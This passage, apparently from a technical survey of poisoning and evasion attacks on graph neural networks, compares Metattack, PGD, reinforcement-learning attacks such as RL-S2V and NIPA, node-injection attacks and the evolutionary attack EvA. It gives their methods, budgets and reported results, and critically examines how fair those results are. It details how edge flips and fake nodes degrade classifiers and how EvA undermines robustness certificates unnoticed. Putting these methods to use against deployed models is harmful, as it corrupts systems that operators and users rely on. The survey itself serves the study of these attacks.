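The GCN closely resembles the surrogate, so Zügner and Günnemann also trained two other kinds of victim on the poisoned graphs. Column Networks (CLN) combine information from neighbours differently. DeepWalk ignores the features and computes unsupervised node embeddings from random walks on the graph, and a logistic regression then classifies the embeddings.

With a budget of 5% of the edges, Meta-Self raised the error of CLN from 17.3% to 20.3% on Cora-ML and from 28.3% to 32.2% on CiteSeer. These increases are smaller than for the GCN, as expected for a victim that differs more from the surrogate. The results for DeepWalk vary far more. Its error rose from 20.3% to 28.1% on Cora-ML, fell slightly from 34.8% to 34.6% on CiteSeer, and rose from 5.3% to 59.0% on PolBlogs, which is worse than guessing between two classes.

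The best attack on the surrogate's own model family is not necessarily the best attack in general. On CiteSeer, DICE raised DeepWalk's error to 39.1%, and the improvised whole-graph version of Nettack raised it to 41.2%.

#### Worse than ignoring the graph

After Meta-Self changed 5% of CiteSeer's edges, both the GCN and CLN did worse than a logistic regression that used only each paper's features. The edges normally help these models, but an operator who suspected this attack would have done better to ignore them.

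This result is easier to produce on CiteSeer, though, because the edges add little accuracy there. The logistic regression was less accurate than the clean GCN but more accurate than the poisoned CLN, which scored 67.8%. The regression's accuracy must therefore lie between about 68% and 71.5%, so the edges added less than four points to the GCN's accuracy. On Cora, the two-layer network mentioned earlier, which doesn't use edges, was about 24 points less accurate than a GCN, so an attack there would have to do far more damage before ignoring the edges became the better choice.

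#### Partial knowledge of the graph

Zügner and Günnemann also gave the attacker only part of the graph. They started from the labelled nodes and added random neighbours until they had 30% of all nodes. They then ran Metattack on this subgraph and copied the flips into the full graph before training the victims.

Without full knowledge of the graph, an attacker with a 10% budget raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%. With full knowledge, the same budget raised it to 34.5%, so the restriction removed about three quarters of the increase. On CiteSeer, under the same restriction, the GCN's error rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%, while CLN's rose from 28.3% to 31.4%. Zügner and Günnemann conclude that their attacks consistently increase the error even in this restricted setting, but the GCN's increase on CiteSeer is too small to distinguish from chance. Much of Metattack's reported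 strength depends on full knowledge of the graph, although the attack can work without it.

#### Which edges does Metattack choose?

About 80% of the flips that Meta-Self made on Cora-ML were insertions. Of all the flips, 71% added an edge between papers from different classes, and 15% deleted an edge between papers in the same class. Both kinds make a paper's neighbours less informative about its topic, as we would expect from the four-paper example.

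But the nodes' classes alone do not explain the damage. DICE makes only flips of these two kinds and has access to every true label, yet on Cora-ML it raised the GCN's error by 1.4 points, while Meta-Self raised it by 7.9. Meta-Self was also slightly more likely to choose nodes with few edges and pairs that were far apart in the graph. Zügner and Günnemann found no clear difference in these respects between the inserted edges and ordinary ones, and left open what makes the chosen edges so harmful.

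### Changing all the edges at once

Metattack treats edges as continuous only to calculate a derivative, and every graph it trains the surrogate on has whole edges. The attack by Xu and colleagues, usually called the PGD (projected gradient descent) attack, instead searches through graphs with fractional edges.

It assigns a number s_uv between 0 and 1 to every pair of nodes, which says how far the attack has flipped that pair. An absent edge with s_uv = 0.3 has strength 0.3, and an existing edge with the same value has strength 0.7. If s is the list of all these numbers and f(s) is an attack loss that falls as the victim does worse, the attack repeats the update

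s ← Π[ s − η ∇f(s) ]

where η is the step size. The projection Π returns the nearest list whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than the budget. To do so, it subtracts the same amount μ from every entry and then sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. If the entries already satisfy the budget after this clipping, μ is 0.

Suppose a step gives three pairs the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the budget is one flip. Subtracting 0.3 and clipping gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 1. A later gradient step can still raise the third pair's value or lower the first's before the attack chooses which pair to flip.

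After the last update, the attack treats each number as a probability and draws random sets of whole flips. In the example, a draw contains only the first flip with probability 0.36 and only the second with probability 0.16. It contains both flips, which exceeds the budget, with probability 0.24, and neither otherwise. Xu and colleagues make 20 draws and keep the one that causes the most misclassifications within the budget.

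The basic attack keeps the model's weights fixed, so it is an evasion attack. An attacker can still use the resulting graph for poisoning, hoping that the edge flips remain harmful after retraining. Xu and colleagues also propose a min-max version, which alternates between changing the edges and training the weights to resist those changes. This version responds to training but does not differentiate through it, because each edge update treats the current weights as constants. It also trains the model on the attack loss, whereas a real operator would minimise the loss on the labelled nodes.

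Xu and colleagues compared these attacks on Cora and CiteSeer with a budget of 5% of the edges. Against a GCN with fixed weights, PGD raised the error on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, while Meta-Self raised it to only 22.7%. This comparison is unfair to Metattack, which chooses edges for their effect after retraining. A greedy attack that also kept the weights fixed, but flipped one edge at a time, is a better baseline. It reached 25.2%, so PGD's search over all the edges together gained almost three points. On CiteSeer, the gain was 1.4 points.

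With retrained weights, the min-max attack reached 30.8% on Cora and Meta-Self reached 29.6%. On CiteSeer, Meta-Self reached 39.7% and the min-max attack 37.5%, although a min-max variant with a different loss came within 0.1 points of Meta-Self. Xu and colleagues caution that the retrained weights came from their own alternating procedure and may be poor, which would add errors that the attack did not cause. These results therefore do not show which attack is better at poisoning.

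Later work supports differentiating through training. In experiments on transfer to other models, *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) finds that attacks with meta-gradients generally do more damage than PGD and other attacks without them. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) combines meta-gradients with PGD in Meta-PGD, which uses the fractional edges of Xu and colleagues but computes its gradients by unrolling training, as Metattack does. Meta-PGD can revise its early edge choices, while Metattack fixes each edge before choosing the next.

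## How does reinforcement learning choose what to poison?

Reinforcement learning chooses what to poison by trial and error. Over many attempts, a program called the agent edits a graph and learns from its rewards which edits tend to do harm. It needs only the model's predictions because it doesn't differentiate through the model.

Reinforcement learning suits evasion better than poisoning, because a poisoner has to train a model before each reward. Accordingly, RL-S2V, the attack by Dai and colleagues, is an evasion attack. NIPA, the node-injection attack by Sun and colleagues, applies much the same method to poisoning, and in its published results it appears to clearly outperform a gradient attack.

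### The value of an edit

In RL-S2V, the state is the target node and the graph as edited so far. Each action adds or deletes one edge. An attempt, or episode, ends after a fixed number of actions, and the agent receives a reward of +1 or −1 only at the end.

The agent needs to know how good an edit is before the episode is over. Its Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards:

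Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state after the edit, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. RL-S2V sets γ to 1.

The four-paper graph from earlier has edges 1–2 and 3–4, with three neural-network keywords on paper 3 and none on paper 4. The attacker wants the model to misclassify paper 1 and may make two edits, but may not change paper 1's own links. The possible first edits are adding 2–3, adding 2–4 and deleting 3–4. Deleting 3–4 alone doesn't affect paper 1, because no path connects it to papers 3 and 4. But the deletion lowers paper 3's degree, so if the attacker then adds 2–3, each of paper 3's keywords reaches paper 1 with a weight of 1/6 instead of 0.136. The neural-network score becomes 0.5, against 0.417 for theory, and the prediction flips. Without the deletion, the neural-network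 score reaches only 0.408.

Deleting edge 3–4 or adding edge 2–3 as the first edit therefore has a Q-value of +1. Adding edge 2–4 first has a Q-value of −1, because no second edit can then make the attack succeed. A method that ranked edits by their immediate effect would give the deletion a score of zero.

These values are unknown at the start, so a neural network estimates them. Training adjusts the network until the two sides of the equation are roughly equal for the edits the agent has tried.

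### Choosing an edge as two nodes

Cora's nodes form 3,665,278 pairs, which is a lot to score before every edit. RL-S2V instead picks one endpoint u and then the other endpoint v, with a separate network for each choice:

Q₁(s, u) = max over v of Q₂(s, u, v)

Each edit now takes about 5,400 scores. But Q₁ has to predict how good the best partner of u will be before Q₂ has scored any partners. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may miss a good edge because Q₂ never scores it.

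*Top K Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Attacks on Heterogeneous Graph Node Classification* (2024) splits the choice in a similar way for graphs with several types of node. The agent first selects a type, then adds or deletes an edge between the target and a node of that type. It learns with REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of each action directly, without Q-values.

Both of RL-S2V's networks are GNNs that score a node by its features and surroundings, so the learned policy can transfer to new targets.

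Dai and colleagues tested this on four networks, where each attack could delete a single edge within two links of the target. The victim was a GCN with fixed weights. The budget was small enough that they could also try every permitted deletion to find the best possible result. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 71.2% under RL-S2V, 71.3% under the white-box gradient attack GradArgmax, and 70.7% under exhaustive search. RL-S2V therefore did about as well as GradArgmax despite seeing only predicted labels and not the weights. But with only one deletion there is no sequence to plan, so the experiment doesn't test whether Q-values help the attack plan ahead.

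The agent then attacked 500 more papers in Cora without querying the victim model about them. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, a little over half the drop from exhaustive search, which lowered it to 70.8%. Random deletions lowered it to 78.4%.

RL-S2V had a larger advantage over the gradient attack, GradArgmax, when the victim classified whole graphs. The task was to classify synthetic graphs by whether they had one, two or three connected components. RL-S2V did more damage than GradArgmax in all twelve combinations of graph size and model depth. In one, it cut accuracy to 49%, while GradArgmax cut it to 75%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model's last step, which pools all the node vectors into one, spreads the gradient so evenly that most pairs of nodes get similar gradients. A genetic attack in the same paper, which used the victim's confidence scores, did slightly more damage than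 RL-S2V.

### NIPA's three choices

NIPA starts by adding fake nodes that have no links and random labels. Each action then consists of three choices, and a separate Q-network guides each of them:

1. Pick one of the fake nodes.
2. Pick any other node, real or fake, and link the two.
3. Pick a new label for the fake node from the first step.

The third network uses only the fake node and the current state, not the chosen neighbour. That state is an average of all node embeddings, joined to an encoding of the fake labels.

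Making the three choices together would require scoring every combination of fake node, neighbour and label. With 10% fake nodes on Cora-ML, there are 281 fake nodes, 3,091 nodes altogether and seven labels, so there are 281 × 3,091 × 7, or about 6.1 million, combinations. Making the choices one at a time requires only 281 + 3,091 + 7 = 3,379 scores.

To compute the reward, the attacker trains a simulated classifier on the poisoned graph, including the fake labels, and measures its error on a validation set. The reward is +1 if the error has risen since the previous action and −1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues reward every action because an episode can contain hundreds of them, and the agent would learn little about any one action from a single reward at the end. They use +1 and −1 instead of the change in accuracy because one edge changes accuracy so little that using the change directly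 made training less stable.

However, the reward does not reflect the size of each change. Suppose four actions take the number of misclassified papers from 100 to 101, 102, 103 and then 90. The rewards add up to +2 before discounting, although the model now makes ten fewer mistakes than at the start. The Cora-ML validation set also has only about 281 papers, and one new edge will often change none of their predictions. NIPA then receives −1 for an edge that may have brought several papers close to being misclassified. Sun and colleagues report that the reward worked in preliminary tests, but they do not compare it with other rewards.

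The rewards come from a simulated classifier and don't depend on the victim, but the attacker must retrain that classifier after every added edge in every episode. The fake nodes are present only while the victim trains, so any damage at test time must come through the victim's weights.

### How much damage did NIPA do?

Sun and colleagues gave each attack enough edges for the fake nodes to have the same average degree as the real ones. A graph's average degree is twice its number of edges divided by its number of nodes, so an attack that added 10% more nodes could add about 20% more edges, or roughly 1,600 on Cora-ML.

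With 10% fake nodes, the GCN's accuracy was as follows, averaged over five runs:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 77.3% | 85.6% |
| Random links | 75.6% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| Preferential attachment | 77.4% | 68.1% | 76.2% |
| Fast gradient attack (FGA) | 76.2% | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| NIPA with random labels | 72.1% | 63.0% | 70.4% |
| NIPA | 69.8% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

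Preferential attachment links fake nodes to other nodes with probability proportional to the other nodes' degree, so well-connected papers get most of the new links. FGA follows the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the edges.

NIPA does the most damage on all three networks, and it needs few fake nodes to have an effect. On Cora-ML, adding 1% fake nodes (28 nodes) lowers accuracy to 79.0%, compared with 84.0% for random links.

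Choosing the labels accounts for a small part of this. On Cora-ML it lowers accuracy by 2.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation of each result (over three points). Still, NIPA did better with chosen labels than with random ones on every network at every budget, so the benefit is probably real.

The attack also does more damage when each fake node has more links and when the original graph is sparser. Sun and colleagues attribute the second effect to real nodes having fewer neighbours in a sparse graph, which gives a fake neighbour more influence.

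They consider the poisoned graphs hard to notice because statistics such as the exponent of the degree distribution change little. On Cora-ML, the exponent goes from 1.89 to 1.84 with 10% fake nodes. The fake nodes' features would probably be easier to spot. Each fake node gets the average of the real features plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, whereas a real paper's keyword vector is mostly zeros and has no negative entries.

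### Was the gradient baseline a fair one?

On Cora-ML, NIPA leads FGA by 6.4 points, but part of that lead is unrelated to the search because FGA had to use random labels. NIPA with random labels is the fairer comparison, and it leads FGA by 4.2 points.

FGA also began from a poor position. The classifier filters out isolated nodes, so the fake nodes were not in the model at first and FGA had no gradient to follow. Sun and colleagues therefore started it on a graph already altered by preferential attachment and let it add and remove the fake nodes' links. On Cora-ML this improved on the starting graph by 1.2 points, but the result was still slightly worse than linking the fake nodes at random. We can't tell from this experiment whether the gradient was of little use or FGA was unable to undo a bad start.

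FGA could have started from the same unlinked nodes as NIPA if the attacker had kept isolated nodes in the surrogate instead of filtering them out. A GCN links every node to itself, so an isolated node still has a well-defined output, and the loss has a derivative with respect to each of its absent edges.

FGA is a weak representative of gradient attacks. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), it uses a static surrogate, so its gradient leaves out how an edge affects training, as does Metattack's first-order approximation. In this experiment, the attack works only through that effect, because the fake nodes are removed before the model makes its test predictions.

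Sun and colleagues cite Metattack but don't compare NIPA with it or any other meta-gradient attack. The published figures on Cora-ML don't suggest that NIPA would do better. Metattack raised a GCN's error by about 18 points with about 800 edge flips, while NIPA lowered accuracy by 15.6 points with about twice as many new edges. The attacks work under different constraints, though, since NIPA can't change existing edges but can add labelled nodes. A proper test would restrict a meta-gradient attack to the links and labels of injected nodes. Until someone runs that test, NIPA's results show that reinforcement learning can poison a graph through fake nodes and that it beat one gradient attack poorly suited to the task, but not that it beats gradient attacks in general.

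### Later attacks

Later researchers have mostly returned to evasion. Dineen, Haque and Bielskas (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks*, did study poisoning, for models that classify whole graphs. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Let Graph be the Go Board*, inject nodes at test time, as does the attack that Lan and Yuan published in July 2026. The feedback these attacks require differs a great deal:

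| Attack | Does the victim retrain? | What the agent learns from | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V | No | The victim's label for the target | Once per episode |
| NIPA | Once, after the attack | The error of the attacker's own classifier | After every added edge |
| Dineen and colleagues | For one epoch after each altered graph | The victim's accuracy on held-out graphs | 10 times per episode |
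| Ju and colleagues | No | The victim's scores for the target | After every added edge |
| Lan and Yuan | No | The victim's scores for the target | At each rewarded step |

Neither injection attack has a reported total number of queries. This is a serious gap because each reward requires a query, and an agent usually needs a great many rewards.

#### Poisoning a collection of graphs

Dineen and colleagues argue that a poisoner of whole-graph classifiers, unlike an evasion attacker, has to decide which training graphs to spoil but can alter those few heavily. Their agent therefore only chooses graphs. Each time it picks one, the program inserts a random cluster of ten nodes, linking each pair with 75% probability. The agent's input is a list of summary statistics for the training set.

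The experiment used 150 synthetic training graphs and 30 test graphs of eight simple types, such as stars, wheels and grids. After every insertion, the victim model trained for one more epoch from its existing weights, and the reward was the drop in its accuracy. With ten insertions per episode and 175 episodes, a single run retrains and tests the victim 1,750 times. Dineen and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the agent sees no weights, but no ordinary outsider could make an operator retrain a model that many times. An attacker could run the procedure on a stand-in model, as NIPA does, and hope that the damage transfers to the real one.

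The agent did modestly better than the only baseline, an agent that picked graphs at random. Even this advantage is uncertain, because one changed prediction among the 30 test graphs moves accuracy by 3.3 points, and the reward and the reported damage both use the same held-out set. The victim was also retrained for only one extra epoch, and training from scratch on the poisoned graphs could produce quite different weights.

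When Dineen and colleagues repeated the test on graphs of 1,500 to 2,000 nodes, the attack did less damage. They suggest that larger graphs let the model draw clearer boundaries between the classes. A simpler explanation is that the inserted cluster still had only ten nodes, so each insertion changed a far smaller share of the graph.

#### Injecting a node without a surrogate

G²A2C, an attack by Ju and colleagues, creates a fake node with features chosen for a particular target and then links it to the graph. They call the attack gradient-free. No gradient passes through the victim or a surrogate, though the agent's own networks learn by gradient descent.

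Q-learning would be awkward here because it has to compare the values of all possible actions. A fake paper in Cora has 1,433 keywords, each present or absent, which allows 2¹⁴³³ different papers. G²A2C uses an actor–critic method instead. One network, the actor, generates the features and picks the links, and a second, the critic, predicts the total reward to come. Training makes the actor's choice more likely if the reward turns out higher than predicted, and less likely if it turns out lower. Dai et al. and Sun et al. had found such methods less stable than Q-learning in preliminary tests, but their agents chose only among nodes and labels.

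The reward for each new edge is the resulting increase in the victim's loss on the target, with a bonus at the end if the prediction has flipped. Without discounting, the intermediate losses cancel, so the increases add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, which is exactly the damage done. The sum of NIPA's +1 and −1 rewards does not measure the damage exactly.

With one fake node and one edge per target, G²A2C raised a GCN's error from 18.4% to 36.3% on Cora and from 21.1% to 49.4% on Citeseer. The best competing attack reached 29.5% and 44.2%. NIPA raised the error on Cora only to 18.6%, but this is little evidence of its strength as a poisoning attack. The GCN wasn't retrained, so NIPA's fake labels couldn't affect it, and NIPA doesn't optimise features. When Ju and colleagues gave NIPA the features from their own generator, the GCN's error on Cora rose to 25.3%.

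The G²A2C paper also claims that its attack holds up better than surrogate-based attacks when the attacker has guessed the wrong architecture, but its results don't support this very well. The experiments kept a GCN as the surrogate for two competing attacks and changed the victim to three other kinds of GNN. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, neither competitor lost more than 2.2 points compared with its result on a GCN, and both often did better. G²A2C did more damage throughout, but it also did more when the victim was a GCN.

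#### Choosing features with the target in mind

Lan and Yuan keep the actor–critic method and the reward based on changes in loss. In their attack, TIRBA, the networks that generate features and choose links exchange information, because the best link for a fake node depends on its features. TIRBA also guides the agent by finding the victim's second most likely class for the target and steering the fake node's features towards the average for that class. To compute the average, the attacker must know the classes of some other nodes, which takes more queries or another source of labels.

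On Cora, TIRBA raised a GCN's error from 19.8% to 63.8%, while G²A2C raised it to 33.1%. TIRBA caused the highest error rate in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four victim models. The main experiments allowed only one fake node and one edge, and TIRBA always uses the first edge to link the fake node to the target. The agent therefore had no link to choose, so these results measure how well it generates features but don't test the joint choice of features and links.

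TIRBA's features may give it an unfair advantage. Its formula produces fractions between 0 and 1, whereas G²A2C rounds its keywords to whole values on datasets like Cora. Unless TIRBA rounds its features before the query, the victim receives a paper with a fractional value for every keyword. The limit on features is also only a penalty during training, so the agent can exceed it.

The same experiments include a gradient attack, a version of PGD adapted to node injection. It did more damage than G²A2C in 10 of the 16 combinations, including all four victims on Cora. G²A2C did more damage to every victim on PubMed, but PubMed is an easy target, where even a random fake node raised the GCN's error from 23.7% to 62.8%. When Lan and Yuan tested TIRBA without each of its parts in turn, removing the hint about the second class weakened the attack most. Much of TIRBA's lead over both PGD and G²A2C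 may therefore come from knowing which features to target, and a gradient attack could use the same hint.

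## What can evolutionary search or graph structure find without gradients?

A genetic algorithm keeps many complete attacks, tests them all, and builds new ones from parts of the best. It needs only a score to rank them, such as the model's accuracy. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, it doesn't learn a policy that it could apply to another graph. Attacks based on graph structure choose nodes or edges by a formula, and some never use a model's output.

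The best evidence for evolutionary search comes from *EvA*, and it concerns evasion. Every experiment in the July 2025 version, including the appendices, attacks a model with fixed weights. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version doesn't mention poisoning experiments either. The results therefore show how well the search picks edges for a fixed model, but not how much harm those edges would do after retraining.

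### Evolving a list of edge flips

EvA numbers every pair of nodes and represents an attack as a list of the pairs to flip. In the four-paper graph from earlier, we can number the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4 from 1 to 6. The graph starts with edges 1–2 and 3–4, so the list [4, 6] adds the edge 2–3 and deletes 3–4. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a population of random lists, each as long as the budget allows.
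2. Apply each list to the clean graph and measure the model's accuracy on the attacked nodes. This is the list's fitness, and the attacker prefers lists that give low accuracy.
3. Keep the best lists. To choose parents for new ones, repeatedly draw two lists at random and take the fitter.
4. Combine the parents by crossover, which joins segments of one list to segments of another.
5. Mutate the new lists by replacing each number with a different one, with a probability of 1%.
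6. Return to step 2.

Crossover can combine two failed attacks into a successful one. Suppose again that paper 3 has three neural-network keywords and paper 4 has none. The list [4, 5] adds edges 2–3 and 2–4, while [5, 6] adds 2–4 and deletes 3–4. Neither changes the prediction for paper 1. Taking 4 from the first list and 6 from the second gives [4, 6], which adds 2–3, deletes 3–4, and changes the prediction. On real graphs, EvA switches between the two parent lists at 30 random points.

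Most of the experiments use 1,024 lists and 500 rounds, or about half a million accuracy measurements per attack. EvA speeds these up by joining many altered graphs into one large graph and running the model on it once. The altered graphs have no edges between them, so they can't affect each other's predictions. The speed-up helps an attacker who has the model on their own computer. *EvA* concedes that so many runs may be unrealistic in some attack scenarios.

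Storing only the flips saves a lot of memory. A full table for Cora-ML has about 7.9 million entries, so a population of 1,024 would need about 8 billion. The budget is a percentage of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, here a test set of 281 papers. About 19% of all edges touch a random tenth of the nodes, so a 5% budget allows roughly 75 flips if each edge counts once, and the whole population takes about 77,000 numbers. Metattack's 5% budget on the same graph is much larger, at 399 flips.

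#### Where to look for new flips

Many of the 3.9 million node pairs in Cora-ML are useless for evasion because they are too far from the attacked nodes to affect their predictions. EvA's targeted mutation therefore draws only pairs that include at least one attacked node, which leaves about 750,000. Its adaptive version also stops anchoring new flips at a node once the model misclassifies it, although other attacked nodes can still link to that node. This requires the attacker to see each node's prediction, not just the overall accuracy.

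This shortcut wouldn't work directly for poisoning. An edge between two training papers can change the learned weights and so affect test papers anywhere in the graph. A poisoner who sampled only pairs that touch the test set would miss these edges.

#### Dividing large graphs

On large graphs, EvA can split the attacked nodes into groups and attack them one after another, starting each attack from the graph left by the previous one. Each group's share of the budget is proportional to the number of edges touching it. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a large citation graph, *EvA* used 98 groups of 500 nodes, with 45 lists and 300 rounds for each group.

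With a 5% budget, the undivided search lowered accuracy on Ogbn-Arxiv from 70.5% to 65.2%, and the divided search lowered it to 51.6%. The divided search can't choose flips for all groups of nodes together, but each smaller search is much easier. On Cora-ML, where the whole problem is already manageable, dividing the nodes didn't help.

Splitting the problem in the same way also considerably improved PRBCD, a gradient attack that considers a random block of node pairs at a time, though EvA with splitting still did more damage. Without splitting, PRBCD did slightly more damage than EvA on Ogbn-Arxiv with a 1% budget, reducing accuracy to 66.3% compared with 66.9%. Some of EvA's success on large graphs therefore comes from splitting, which doesn't depend on evolutionary search.

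### How much does EvA gain over gradient attacks?

On average, *EvA* reports about 11 percentage points more damage than the best earlier attack. The gain is larger on Cora-ML with a GCN as the victim, where EvA lowers accuracy from 81.1% to 53.0% at a 5% budget and PRBCD lowers it to 66.5%. Among the 281 test papers, EvA causes about 79 new errors with roughly 75 flips, or about one error per flip, while PRBCD causes 41.

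The lead is much smaller in some other experiments:

- On Amazon-Computers, a network of products that customers often buy together, EvA leaves accuracy at 65.7% with a 5% budget, compared with 66.9% for PRBCD.
- The main experiments are inductive. In the transductive setting with a 15% budget, three attacks, including EvA and PRBCD, leave a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML between 58.7% and 60.8%. EvA's lead there is at most 2.1 points, while in the inductive setting it is 15 points.
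- When each node's degree can change by no more than half, a gradient attack by Gosch and colleagues does more damage than the matching version of EvA on PubMed with a 15% budget. It lowers accuracy to 56.8%, compared with 61.0% for EvA.

*EvA* describes its transductive results as consistent with its other results, which obscures how much its lead shrinks in that setting. It also says that its locally constrained version is consistently better than the gradient attack, but the PubMed result contradicts this. The transductive result matters particularly for poisoning, because a poisoner can do the most damage in that setting.

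### Is the gain due to the objective or the search?

Genetic attacks on graphs date back to 2018, when Dai and colleagues tested one alongside RL-S2V. Their version evolves a population of 100 altered graphs over ten rounds. Crossover keeps the edges two parents share and a random selection of the rest, while mutation moves one end of a flipped edge to another node. Fitness is the victim's loss on the target.

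*EvA* says this attack was not competitive with gradient attacks, but in the original one-deletion test on Cora, it did about as much damage as the gradient attack GradArgmax, and in the original tests on whole-graph classification, it did more in all twelve experiments. However, searching for one harmful deletion near a target is far easier than searching for dozens of flips that must work together across a test set.

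For this larger problem, the choice of fitness makes an enormous difference. *EvA* first ran its genetic algorithm on Cora-ML with cross-entropy as the fitness and mutations drawn from the whole graph, then changed each part separately. The table gives the GCN's accuracy after each attack, along with PRBCD's results in the same setting:

| Attack | 2% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget | 15% budget |
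|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ordinary mutation | 80.3% | 78.9% | 76.9% | 75.1% |
| Cross-entropy, adaptive mutation | 76.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, ordinary mutation | 69.4% | 54.0% | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Accuracy, adaptive mutation (EvA) | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| PRBCD | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 52.7% |

With a 5% budget, replacing cross-entropy with accuracy increases the damage by about 25 points. Adding adaptive mutation then increases it by only one more point, but by more than six with a 10% budget. Cross-entropy does badly because it keeps rising as the model's confidence in a wrong answer grows, so the search can waste flips on papers that the model already misclassifies.

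The table shows why EvA does better than earlier genetic attacks, but not why it does better than PRBCD. As *EvA* points out, PRBCD already uses the tanh-margin loss, which is better than cross-entropy and gives little extra credit for making a wrong prediction more wrong. When EvA used a margin-based loss as its fitness function, it did only slightly less damage than with accuracy. EvA and PRBCD therefore produced very different results with similar objectives, which suggests that most of EvA's lead comes from the search.

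*EvA* hypothesizes that PRBCD gets stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the attack, while EvA's varied population lets it explore further. The experiments don't separate this from another possible cause, the loss of quality when PRBCD converts fractional edges to whole ones. More computing time doesn't seem to help PRBCD much, since it barely improved with more steps or with blocks of up to 4 million pairs, while EvA kept improving with larger populations and more rounds.

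EvA's accuracy score also relies on the true labels of the attacked papers. A real attacker would usually have to use the victim's predictions on the clean graph instead. About one paper in five on Cora-ML would then have the wrong label, and the search might use flips to change predictions that were already wrong.

### Attacking one node

Accuracy is a poor fitness measure when the attacker has only one target, because it is 1 until the prediction changes and 0 afterwards. Every failed attack therefore has the same fitness. In the four-paper example, [4, 5] and [5, 6] both leave the prediction for paper 1 unchanged, but the difference between the neural-network and theory scores is −0.07 for the first list and −0.42 for the second, so a search that uses this difference can distinguish them.

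*EvA* still uses a proxy, the tanh-margin loss, when it attacks a single node, because accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1 and gives the search too little guidance. With many targets, accuracy can guide the search because some candidate attacks cause a few more errors than others.

The single-node experiments raised the budget from one flip to ten, stopping once the prediction changed. PRBCD did better than EvA with one flip but worse with two or more. On Cora-ML, PRBCD still failed on 16 nodes after ten flips, while EvA failed on only 2.

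The result for one flip isn't surprising, because crossover has nothing to combine when each list holds one number. An attacker could also test all 2,809 possible links to the target in Cora-ML. With several flips, testing every set of flips soon becomes impractical, and combining partial solutions becomes useful.

EvA also finds different kinds of edges than PRBCD. With a 10% budget on the whole test set, both attacks made most of their flips at nodes with few edges. But EvA made more flips than PRBCD at well-connected nodes and at nodes the model classified by a wide margin. It also exceeded the limit on changes to a node's degree less often, even when the search didn't enforce that limit.

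### Objectives that have no useful gradient

An evolutionary attack can use almost any objective that changes when a few edges change. *EvA* uses this flexibility to attack two methods that help an operator judge how far to trust a prediction.

EvA can attack robustness certificates, which guarantee that a prediction will stay the same if an attacker makes no more than a given number of changes. To calculate a certificate, the operator randomly alters many copies of the graph, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote for every node. A large enough majority proves that the permitted changes can't overturn the vote. Counting votes and comparing them with a threshold has no useful derivative, but EvA doesn't need one to minimise the number of certified nodes.

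Running this calculation in full for every list would be very slow. EvA therefore saves the random copies of the clean graph and redraws only the entries that an attack has flipped. It also cuts the population to a tenth of its usual size. This makes the estimates less exact during the search, so the final test uses the full procedure.

In an experiment on Cora-ML, the certificates protected against up to three edge deletions. An attack with a 5% budget reduced the share of nodes with both a correct prediction and a certificate to below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The accuracy of the majority vote stayed the same, so an operator who checked only accuracy on held-out labels would not have noticed the attack.

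The other method is conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. It uses a calibration sample to decide how large the sets must be. EvA could push coverage, the share of sets that contain the true class, below the chosen probability, or make the sets large enough to be less useful. Both attacks also worked on a GCN with adversarial training, which means training on attacked graphs, although its coverage fell more slowly.

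EvA's tests cover only evasion, but at least one other evolutionary attack addresses poisoning. *SOPA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses bilevel evolutionary optimisation against models that learn node embeddings without labels. It reports an average accuracy reduction of 3% compared with existing attacks when only the graph's structure is changed, and 4.5% when node attributes are changed too. Both figures are well below EvA's average lead, but the victims and competing attacks are different, so the gap isn't evidence that evolutionary search is less useful for poisoning.

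### Estimating effects from the victim's answers

An attacker who can query a model but not differentiate it can try to estimate the gradient. If f(A) is the victim's loss on graph A, and E_uv is a matrix that changes only the edge between u and v, then for a small number h

∂f/∂a_uv ≈ [ f(A + h·E_uv) − f(A) ] / h

Estimating the whole gradient this way on Cora-ML would take one query for the clean graph and one for each of its 3,946,645 node pairs. Another method uses fewer queries by changing all the pairs at once in a random direction and measuring the slope in that direction. Averaging over many directions approximates the gradient, but with few queries the estimate is very noisy.

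The formula also requires a victim model that accepts fractional edges. If the model accepts only ordinary graphs, the smallest change is flipping a whole edge. A query then measures the flip's actual effect, which is more useful to the attacker than the derivative.

#### When the victim returns only a label

Most flips leave the label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only labels can instead measure how far they must perturb the graph in a given direction before the label changes.

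In the four-paper graph, suppose the attacker gives the flip 2–3 a weight of 1 and the flip 3–4 a weight of 0.5. The attacker multiplies both weights by the same number and makes each flip once its scaled weight reaches 0.5. The prediction for paper 1 changes only after both flips, when the multiplier reaches 1. If the attacker raises the weight of 3–4 to 0.625, the prediction changes at a multiplier of 0.8. The attacker learns from this drop that the second flip should have more weight, even though the victim accepts only whole edges and returns only labels.

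Getting this information takes many queries. Finding a multiplier between 0 and 2 to within 0.01 takes about eight, since each query halves the remaining range, and the attacker must repeat the search for every direction they want to test.

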